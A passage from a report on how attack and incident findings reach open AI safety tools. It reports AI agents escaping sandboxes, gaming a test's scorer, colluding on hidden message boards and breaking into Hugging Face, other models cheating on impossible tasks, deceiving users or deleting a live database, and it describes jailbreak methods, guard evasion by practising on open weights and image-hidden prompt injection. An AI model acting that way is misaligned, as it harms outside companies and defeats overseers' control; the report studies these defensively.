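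In these figures, an attack succeeds if the guard passes the message and its original meaning is intact. The main model behind the guard could still refuse to answer. But the program also got DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model of the kind the start-up might use, to give harmful answers to 99.7% of the requests, in 2.4 tries on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best of the four models, at 78.2% and 28 tries. The researchers attacked guards and main models separately, and a message that has to get past both would presumably take more tries.

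A guard that checks the main model's answers as well as the prompts may not catch many more attacks. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on ten kinds of jailbreak aimed at an older chatbot. It caught 67.6% of the attacks from the prompts alone and 72.0% when it also checked the answers.

Different defences complement one another better. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) first tried 19 attacks on undefended models, then tested five representative attacks against defences used alone and in combination. The defences included guards on prompts and answers, and programs that rewrite the user's message. No single defence was best against every attack, but some combinations gave substantial protection without making the model much less useful. The attackers had up to 80 tries per request, which makes this better evidence than a test with one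 try, but the study covers only attacks in a single message.

Hardly any of these tests include conversations in which the user works towards the harmful request step by step. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill this gap with 1,364 adversarial conversations in Italian. A guard that does well on single messages may do much worse when no single message is clearly harmful.

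### Guards that keep learning

If attackers keep changing their methods, one answer is to keep retraining the guard. Qi and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen3Guard on whatever their attack program had just gotten past it. They also disguised harmless requests in the same ways as the attacks and trained the guard to let those through. Without this step, the guard could have learned to flag anything that looked disguised.

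The resulting guard, DARWIN-Guard, caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public test sets, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard. DARWIN-Guard allowed nearly all ordinary harmless prompts. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it flagged 20%, compared with 41% for a version trained without disguised harmless requests.

The researchers also kept some families of attack out of the training. After the guard trained against a collection of 50 disguises, 54% of these unseen attacks got past it. After the collection grew to 200, 26% did. When the researchers instead continued training with the same 50 disguises, 49% did. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety of the attacks rather than the amount of training.

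Knowing about an attack is therefore useful for more than blocking that attack. A company that learns of one privately can also use it to make its guard somewhat better at stopping attacks that nobody has reported. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share repositories of jailbreaks, so they may benefit in this way from one another's findings. Outside developers can get part of the same benefit from published attacks, and DARWIN-Guard is free to download. But the same team built both the attacks and the guard, and a quarter of the unseen attacks still succeeded.

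GuardrailAgent, a system by Chang and colleagues, learns without retraining any model. It stores known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack methods from research papers and examples of the answers that successful jailbreaks produce. A general language model compares each new message with this material. If the first check misses an attack but the system detects the harmful answer, it adds the prompt to the stored material.

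With its stores empty, the system caught 3.3% of attacks. After it had processed an average of 90 attack prompts, it caught 80.0%. With full stores it caught 93.1% from the prompts alone, but that figure is less informative because the researchers had filled the stores from public collections and several of the test attacks are famous. The result from empty stores is more relevant to a private warning. The imagined report on the spreadsheet attack contained sixty working prompts, two thirds of the number GuardrailAgent needed. A small developer who received such a report could use it without training anything.

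### Practising against a published guard

The company that runs a closed guard sees every failed attempt to get past it, and can record the attempt, limit the number of tries or close the account. An attacker who downloads an open guard can practise on that copy as many times as they like without anyone noticing.

A private copy also gives the attacker more information per attempt. The start-up's users see only whether the app answers, but someone with the weights can read the guard's score. If a change of wording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.90, the attacker knows the change helped, even though the guard would still block the message. The attacker can also use the weights to calculate which changes to the text would lower the score fastest.

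The figures from Qi and colleagues suggest that publishing the weights of today's guards adds less danger than one might expect. Their program got past Qwen3Guard in about three tries without looking at the weights. A company would hardly notice three odd messages from one account, so hiding the guard on a server would not have helped much. The danger of publishing the weights grows as guards improve. If an attack took thousands of tries, a company running a closed guard would have a good chance of noticing, while the publisher of an open guard would have none.

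The attacker also has to know which guard the start-up uses, and the start-up can make practice on the public version less reliable by changing the threshold, fine-tuning the guard on its own data or adding a second one. An attack prepared on one model sometimes still works on another. Luo and Han tested a well-known method that tunes attacks on an open model. Its prompts succeeded against GPT-3.5 for 99% of the harmful requests, compared with 56% without the attack. Against Claude Sonnet 4 they succeeded for 2%, fewer than the plain requests. These results are for main models, and guards that share a base model or training data may be more alike.

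Defenders of open guards reply that publication also lets honest researchers find flaws, and Young's study is good evidence for this. Young left out commercial guards because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Among the open guards, Young found two that sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young notified organisations that use the tested guards before publishing the results, and withheld the detailed attack templates.

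The most realistic danger of this failure is that the app gets no verdict and treats the message as safe. A developer who knows about the flaw can prevent this with a line of code that blocks any message without a clear verdict. Young calls the failure especially dangerous because the guard itself produces the harmful text, but users would see that text only if the app displayed the guard's output, and developers have no reason to build it that way.

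Outsiders can test closed systems too, and BELLS-O includes several, among them Lakera Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. But outsiders can't repair a closed guard as they can an open one. DARWIN turned Qwen3Guard, an open guard, into a stronger one and published the result. Attackers can still exploit the flaw against a start-up using the original guard until it installs the repaired version.

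## How long does a new threat take to reach open tools?

An attack usually goes through six stages before an open tool protects anyone against it. Someone finds the attack, tells other developers privately, and later publishes it. Then a researcher adds it to a dataset, a publisher builds protection against it into a new version of a tool, and developers install that version. Public records give dates for only some of these stages.

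| Stage | Can outsiders date it? |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Seldom, though a few companies give the dates of their tests |
| Private sharing | Almost never; the Frontier Model Forum gives no dates for its members' warnings |
| Publication | Nearly always, from the paper or announcement |
| Entry in a dataset | Sometimes; Promptfoo's database of attacks dates each entry |
| Release of a tool | Yes, but publishers rarely list the attacks that a release covers |
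| Installation | No |

Some attacks skip stages or take them in a different order. A jailbreak may circulate on a forum for months before any company notices it. A guard model may detect a new attack on the first day because it resembles an old one. For an attack the guard doesn't detect, the head start from a private warning depends on when the attack was discovered and privately shared, and those dates are the hardest to find.

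### Release dates

| Tool | First release | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 December 2023 | Version 2, April 2024; version 3, July 2024; version 4, 29 April 2025 |
| Prompt Guard | July 2024 | Version 2, 29 April 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | No new version known |
| HarmBench | February 2024 | No new version known |
| AILuminate safety benchmark | 4 December 2024 | Version 1.1, which added French, February 2025 |
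| AILuminate jailbreak benchmark | October 2025 (draft, version 0.5) | Version 0.7, 16 February 2026 (method only) |

Meta released the second Llama Guard a little over four months after the first, the third about three months later, and the fourth nine months after that. By August 2026, at least fifteen months after the fourth, Meta had not released a fifth.

The timing of Llama Guard releases seems to have depended more on Meta's main models than on new attacks. Meta (2024) released Llama Guard 2 under the Llama 3 licence, which is dated 18 April 2024. Llama Guard 3 came out alongside Llama 3.1, and Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down version of Llama 4 Scout. Meta has since started a new model family, Muse, whose main model, Muse Spark, is closed. If Meta releases no more Llama models, it will have no obvious occasion to release a Llama Guard 5.

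Meta still distributes the Purple Llama tools. In August 2026 its developer site listed Llama Guard 4 alongside the Muse models and still described Prompt Guard 2 as a "New Updated Model". The technology site Tech Jack Solutions also listed Llama Guard 4 as the current release in mid-2026. There is no public sign that Meta has trained either guard on attacks discovered since April 2025. Small repairs to the surrounding code would not make up for this, because a guard's ability to recognize attacks is in its weights.

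The benchmarks are no newer. The last known update to AILuminate's safety test is version 1.1, which added French two months after insideHPC announced the original. Researchers testing open tools in 2026 still used the first gpt-oss-safeguard models and HarmBench's 510 requests. Cisco (2026), by contrast, updates its security leaderboard on a rolling basis.

In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* (2025), MLCommons invited outsiders to submit new jailbreaks for future versions. But in its FAQ on the draft, it promised regular updates only after version 1.0, which is overdue.

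The method in version 0.7 would also make each addition slow. Someone has to document how the attack works, assign it to exactly one category, write code that reproduces it, generate variants, and check how well the judge performs on attacks of that kind. Maple and colleagues limit the benchmark's reported results to a top tier of attack mechanisms and leave the others for research. MLCommons (2026) plans to review the categories periodically but does not say how often. This care is appropriate for a benchmark, but developers who want to know about this month's attacks need another source.

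### Early access for Meta's partners

On the day it released Llama Guard 4, Meta launched the Llama Defenders Program, which offers selected organisations a mix of open, early-access and closed tools. The program started with three tools. One labels a company's internal documents by sensitivity, so that an AI system does not retrieve and reveal the wrong ones. Meta published it on the public code site GitHub. The other two detect AI-generated speech and audio watermarks, to help companies catch scams and phishing. Meta first worked with the telephone companies AT&T and Bell Canada and the customer-service software company Zendesk to build the audio detectors into their systems. Other organisations could request information through a website.

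A year later, Meta still named the same three partners on its protections page. There may be others that it does not name.

The programme shows that a frontier developer can give outsiders tools before, or instead of, publishing them. But the programme's tools deal with scams and leaked documents, and Meta has not described any that deal with jailbreaks or said that it tells partners about new attacks. Joining would probably make little difference to how soon the start-up with the tutoring app heard about the spreadsheet trick.

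### How old is the knowledge in a release?

The time between releases is not the same as the age of the knowledge in them. Suppose a publisher releases a guard every *T* months and stops collecting training examples *c* months before each release. An attack that becomes public just before the collection ends waits *c* months. One that becomes public a day later misses that release and waits about *T* + *c* months. If attacks appear at a steady rate, then:

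average wait = *T*/2 + *c*

If a tool has a new release every nine months and each release takes three months to prepare, a new threat takes three to twelve months to reach it, or seven and a half on average. The three months are a guess, because publishers seldom reveal when they stopped collecting examples. The estimate also assumes that the publisher notices every attack at once and decides to include it, so real waits are probably longer.

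A new release can also contain old knowledge. Llama Guard 4 uses the same hazard categories as Llama Guard 3, so its list of harms was nine months old when it came out.

Datasets are sometimes much faster. Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database*, from which Iyer and colleagues took the papers for their audit, lists the date of each paper and the date Promptfoo analysed it. For the ten most recent papers, the delay ranged from 5 to 18 days and averaged about nine.

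Those ten papers make the database look faster than it is, because a paper can be among the newest entries only if Promptfoo analysed it quickly. Promptfoo analysed all ten in a seven-minute span on 9 September 2026, evidently as a batch. On 1 December, the latest analysis was still from that day, so a paper published on 10 September would have waited almost twelve weeks. The database had grown from 959 entries to 985 in the seven weeks before the September batch, so the pause probably left out a few dozen papers.

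An entry briefly describes the finding, lists the affected models and links to the paper. An engineer can learn from it that an attack exists, but she still has to read the paper, reproduce the attack and find a way to block it.

### Five attacks from discovery to tool

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Meta's first package of safety tools, released fifteen months later, included nothing to detect it. Meta released its first detector, Prompt Guard, in July 2024, 22 months after Willison named the problem. A private warning would not have shortened the delay, because everyone in the field already knew about the problem. Willison suspected that Meta's researchers had left prompt injection out of the first package because they, like everyone else, had no idea how to fix it.

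Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published in April 2024, fills a very long prompt with invented conversations in which an AI system answers harmful questions. After enough examples, the model answers the attacker's real question in the same way. Anthropic told other developers before it told the public, but there is no record of how far in advance. Prompt Guard 2 came out a year after publication. The attack depends on the number of examples, which Prompt Guard 2 cannot measure because it processes a long prompt only in short pieces. It might still flag one of the pieces as suspicious.

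Skeleton Key is a jailbreak that persuades a model to answer any request, adding only a warning when the answer is harmful. Microsoft tested it on several companies' models in April and May 2024, told the affected developers, and published it on 26 June, roughly one to three months after the tests. Microsoft added the attack to PyRIT, its free testing program, at the same time, so outside developers could check their own models immediately, although PyRIT only tests for an attack and does not block it. The step from publication to an open tool was unusually short because Microsoft had found the attack and also maintained the tool.

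On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model with strong safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not check their nationality quickly enough. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

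Anthropic had a working defence within 18 days of the government's order. This fix got more attention than most because Anthropic had a suspended product to restore. Outside developers got a one-sentence description of the technique, but not the prompts or access to the classifier. Anthropic did not name any open tool that tests for or blocks the attack. It also did not say whether Amazon's report had gone through the Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong.

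Outside developers may not have missed much in this case. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The technique had bypassed a deliberately wide safety margin around Fable 5, and most other developers had no such margin to fix. But they had to take Anthropic's word for this, because they couldn't test the unpublished technique on their own guards.

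The draft severity scale that Anthropic published soon afterwards also gives companies a reason to keep such techniques to themselves. Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score, because it scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. Anthropic also scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to the tools available at the time. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would score zero today. By this measure, publishing an old jailbreak becomes less dangerous as other models improve, so companies could release some findings later at little risk.

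The most recent attack also has the clearest public dates. *Repeat-After-Me*, a paper dated 3 September 2026, describes how instructions hidden in images of documents can take over an AI agent. It reports tests on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Promptfoo added the attack to its database six days after the paper, but neither Prompt Guard 2 nor Llama Guard 4 is designed to catch instructions hidden in images. Prompt Guard 2 accepts only text, and Llama Guard 4 reads images but has no category for injected instructions.

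### How fast dangerous capabilities spread

While findings are still reaching open tools, open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Researchers measure the gap by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model on the same tests, then counting the months between their releases.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI considers the network result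 weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

Other estimates for hacking fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

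Estimates of overall ability vary more. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026, while CAISI considered GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The blogger yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis scores in *How far behind is open-source AI?* to calculate gaps of 2.2 to 9.8 months for different models, with 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

The measured gap between open-weight models and the frontier also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may have trained them on material that resembles the public tests. If so, some of the shorter estimates understate the gap.

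Even the longer estimates are shorter than the current wait for a new Llama Guard. Opus 4.6 came out nine months after Llama Guard 4. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6's hacking skills four months later, and Meta still had not released a new guard. Meta's earlier pace of nine months between releases would also have been too slow, since the formula gives an average wait of seven and a half months, compared with four to seven for hacking skills to reach open-weight models. With three months between releases, as between Llama Guard 2 and 3, the average wait would be four and a half months.

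However, these figures compare two different things. A guard can flag a request for a computer virus regardless of how well the main model can write one. A more capable main model mainly increases the damage when the guard misses something. If the start-up replaced its main model with GLM-5.2, an old jailbreak that the guard misses could give users much better help with hacking.

The main model might add little protection of its own. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

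A serious hacker, however, has little reason to jailbreak a tutoring app, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without a guard. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude model. Slow updates to guards do more harm when the attacker needs the start-up's own system, for example to make its agent send out students' records. They also matter for ordinary users, such as a teenager who finds a jailbreak online and asks the app about self-harm.

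AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Outside developers can use some of this time too, because news of new capabilities often becomes public quickly. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, public warnings followed. A small company could then start securing its systems months before an open-weight model caught up. Without access to the closed models, however, it could not use them to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

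Releasing an update can help attackers target developers who have not yet installed it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates. An attacker could try something similar with an open guard by running thousands of prompts through the old and new versions and keeping those that only the new one blocks. Those prompts would still get past the guard of any developer who had not updated.

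## Which findings never reach open tools?

A new version of Meta's Llama Guard might well detect the spreadsheet trick. But a guard model only labels text, so the start-up with the tutoring app would not learn from it that language models had become able to break into company networks, or that agents had attacked an outside company during a test at OpenAI. Faster releases would not help with findings like these. Other findings could be built into an open tool, but the people who hold them deliberately keep them out.

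### Tests that could teach an attacker

An information hazard is a risk that publishing a piece of information will help someone do harm. Tests of dangerous knowledge are a clear example. To test whether a model can correct a mistake in a procedure for making a weapon, a tester needs the procedure, the mistake and the correction, and anyone who downloads the question and its answer key gets all three.

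In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to build a test they could safely publish. Their test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which specialists wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the released dataset.

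The questions avoid the most dangerous knowledge and instead cover research that a person would have to understand before starting on a weapon, neighbouring topics, and single components of an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and the team dropped any that a specialist considered sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Lawyers helped check the dataset against US export controls.

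The team removed 122 biology questions in this way and kept them as a private test, which let them check whether the public questions were a good substitute. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on both sets. A developer testing these two models with only the public set would therefore have learned nearly as much as one with both.

Li and colleagues also used WMDP to test a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They compared the model's internal activity when a prompt called it a novice in a subject with its activity when a prompt called it an expert. They trained the model to shift towards the novice pattern on hazardous texts while leaving its activity on ordinary texts unchanged. Yi-34B's score on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 72.9%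 to 69.0%, though the method also removed some knowledge of introductory virology.

The method is less useful to outside developers because Li and colleagues designed it for closed models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to fine-tune the removed knowledge back in.

WMDP scores are also hard to interpret. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a working plan. Yi-34B already answered three quarters of the biology questions correctly in 2024. Current open-weight models are far more capable and presumably score higher, so their developers can no longer use WMDP to rule out the risk, and a high score doesn't show how large the risk is.

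Testers keep their harder and more realistic tests private, so outsiders may see only the conclusion. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also contributed to WMDP, reviewed the chemical and biological risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that SecureBio judged the risk "very low but not negligible" for known types of weapon, and low but much more uncertain for new ones. That verdict is useful to a government, but the maker of a different model cannot use it to find out whether its own model is safer.

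Some cybersecurity material is private too, including some CyberGym files. CyberGym is a benchmark of hacking tasks. But restricting access works only if the storage is secure. OpenAI found that its agents had copied a private CyberGym archive in July 2026 and put an encrypted copy in a public dataset.

The case for withholding these tests is still strong. Nobody can take back a published question, and one malicious reader can make publishing it a mistake. MLCommons withholds AILuminate's attack strings for a similar reason. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data.

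Li and colleagues reply that private tests have held back research on reducing the danger. They add that such tests cover only a few specific routes to harm, so a model that passes may still be dangerous in other ways. Outside developers also complain that those who most need the tests often cannot get them. The maker of an open-weight model cannot recall it, so a bad test result is useful mainly before release. The Frontier Model Forum's plan to share material too sensitive to publish could help outside developers, if it ever extends to them.

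### Blocking a topic and reporting a capability

A guard can block every request on a subject without the developer who uses it learning that the subject has become more dangerous. Suppose a user of the tutoring app asks for help breaking into a company's network. Llama Guard 4 would flag the message the same way whether the best models at the time could barely write a working exploit or could carry out the whole attack alone.

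The start-up needs to know the difference because it has to defend its own systems as well as its chat window. In July, OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and used credentials of this kind to get further into the company's systems. Knowing that agents can do this, unlike seeing a guard's labels, would prompt a founder to search the start-up's own public files for passwords and replace any she found.

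Benchmarks come closer because they measure what models can do, but they cover only what their designers thought to test. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running in July, checks whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a given program. Its score would not have shown that hundreds of agents could organise themselves to attack another company.

A change that looks minor can also give a model new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for very long periods. For one task, it was told to post results only to the company's Slack, but the public project it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up.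 OpenAI's existing evaluations, designed for shorter tasks, had missed this behaviour.

Outsiders could not have discovered it, because only a few OpenAI employees had access to the model. The same was true of the research model that did most of the damage in July. Public benchmarks can reveal a capability only after a company releases a model that has it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. It does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so it is an outside developer. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems without being told to. They were looking for a way to cheat on ExploitGym, a test they were taking.

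| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave one another messages on an internal package server and use it to reach the internet; an OpenAI team notices some of this | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | Nothing |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the server software to its maker, JFrog | Nothing |
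| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An autonomous agent system did it, using an unknown model |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The attack came from a hacking test with reduced safeguards |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | How the agents cooperated, and which signs OpenAI had missed |

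Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, gave the first public warning. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts detected the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were involved.

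OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity internally, as the company said in its first statement (OpenAI, 2026), but the technical report dates the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some.

OpenAI had earlier chances to warn other companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert of 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The alert came two weeks before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A warning then could have been valuable, but OpenAI's incident response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant, and members of a private exchange can share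 only what they have recognised as worth reporting.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had joined the message board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first said that the models wanted the test's solutions.

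The investigators' terms excluded the incidents during training and OpenAI's own response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these 198 may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This gives other developers good reason to check that the long tasks they give agents can be done, and to let the agents stop if a task is impossible.

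Public disclosure also prompted Anthropic to look for similar escapes. It found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, but the private exchange there had apparently not prompted such a search.

### Could a guard model have carried this warning?

OpenAI says the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the models' risky answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. OpenAI switched them off to measure what the models could do. But the flags would not have revealed the escape, because every ExploitGym task asks for an exploit, so a content classifier would also flag a model that stayed in its sandbox and did as it was told.

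When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. The company instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. A filter that checks only the text cannot reliably distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying it out.

A monitor that compares an agent's actions with its task has a better chance of catching dangerous actions. OpenAI replayed parts of the incident through its auto-review system, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, an open tool based on a similar idea, might also have caught some of them. Either could have stopped an agent and alerted the company running it, but other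 developers would have learned of the problem only if that company told them.

Content benchmarks such as AILuminate could not have conveyed the warning, because they include no server for a model to break into and no other agents for it to interact with.

Most open defences for agents look for prompt injections, and the July attack had none. Agents commonly cause harm without one. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Texas A&M University examined 72 incidents in which an agent had caused real harm. In 62 of them, there was no attacker. The agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live database.

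### Programs that test how models behave

The best counterexample is a group of free programs that test what a model does when it has tools and an opportunity to misbehave. Inspect, from Britain's AISI, is the general framework that connects a test to almost any model, runs the test and displays the records. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, runs on Inspect and looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, generates many tests for one chosen behaviour.

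A Petri audit starts with a seed, a short description of a situation in plain English. For its tutoring agent, the start-up might write that a teacher needs a progress report by the end of the day, that one mark is missing, and that the agent can probably find it in a folder the teacher has told it not to open. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains how three models take it from there:

- The auditor invents the teacher and the school, writes the agent's instructions and plays the user. When the agent calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
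- The target is the model under test. If it refuses to go along, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
- The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as flattering the user or doing something dangerous. It must justify each score by citing particular messages.

A conversation lasts at most 30 turns by default. Running all 170-plus built-in seeds takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model fees, but the engineer can start with a few. She should read the terms of the company whose model she is testing, because some companies block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

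Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) reported results for named models. Each of two auditors ran 181 seeds against every model, and three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the resulting 362 conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an unrequested action and then misdescribing it when questioned. A start-up choosing a model for an agent could use these results. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on how strongly the chosen seeds tempt a model to misbehave.

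Newer models often recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed such awareness by a median of 47%. A later add-on, Dish, runs the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in real use. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its ordinary products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

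An audit can also miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of a thousand, 362 independent conversations have a 70% chance of containing no example. Because the auditor invents the tool results, the target model cannot find flaws in a real server. Petri can therefore show that a model would try to escape its sandbox, but not whether it would succeed. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but it learned of the break-ins in April only when it went back to look.

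With Petri's third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that people would trust the results as neutral. Meridian Labs now maintains Petri with AISI's red team and has integrated Bloom. AISI has also used Petri as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

### From incident to test

Real incidents do reach open tests, but slowly and without a set process. Anthropic recommends them as inspiration for Petri seeds and invites anyone to contribute, but does not say which seeds came from which incidents. The built-in collection has about as many seeds as it had in January. OpenAI built evaluations from the failures of its long-running model and found that improving the model's results on them made it safer in use. It published descriptions of the failures but did not release the evaluations with them.

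Outside researchers have moved faster. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) cites a reproduction of the Hugging Face incident for alignment testing, which Van Roy published in September, about two months after the attack. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a public test of cheating on coding and command-line tasks, cited the incident in August. *How good are slop-vestigators?* turned another incident, in which OpenAI agents had left messages for one another on a public wiki, into an Inspect test of how well AI agents can investigate such incidents. The best models recovered up to 51% of what the original investigators had found.

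Some tests of cheating were public before July. One, ImpossibleBench, measures how readily models exploit the test cases meant to check their work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) shows how cheap such a test can be. In September and October, its researchers gave five models coding tasks that could not be solved honestly. The 600 attempts cost $14.23 in total. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. When the same study described dilemmas to GPT-5.6 and asked what it would do, it never endorsed a shortcut.

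Outsiders could have learned from a test like this before the attack that a model tends to cheat when a task is impossible, but they would not have learned that such a model could break out of OpenAI's sandbox and into another company.

Wang and colleagues have gone furthest in turning incidents into tests. Their system, ROGUE-AI, collected 253 reports of agents causing harm and rebuilt 96 of the incidents as tests that run offline. Each test comes with a control that is identical except for the suspected cause. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in 2025, so one version of that test connects the agent's work to the live database and the other connects it to a temporary copy. Without the control, a developer could not tell whether the connection to the live database or the task had led to the deletion.

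The system reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its attempts. Five current models made the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of control runs. One test recreates an incident in which an OpenAI agent entered restricted parts of Australian government health websites. In that test, the five models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. The government opened an investigation in September, and the test was public in November.

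Building a test cost $3.28 on average, and auditing a new model with the whole collection costs between $0.54 and $47, so even the start-up could afford it. The tests are free to download and extend. But they depend on someone reporting the incident, and the details in reports are often wrong; Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253. An offline copy also cannot recreate a break-in that relied on a flaw in software the copy does not contain.

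The tests have already led to a simple protection. After each tool result, the researchers added a warning that named the hazard and its possible consequence, such as that running the tests would delete the live database. The rate of harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the rate remained between 83% and 98%. The start-up could add such warnings to its tutoring agent in an afternoon for any hazard it already knows about.

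## Do outside developers use open tools, and does the protection last?

Developers of open-weight models use open safety tools. Several have tested their models with published prompts and free attack programs, and some have published poor results for their own models. There is much less evidence that open tools protect these models in everyday use.

### Open tests in developers' own reports

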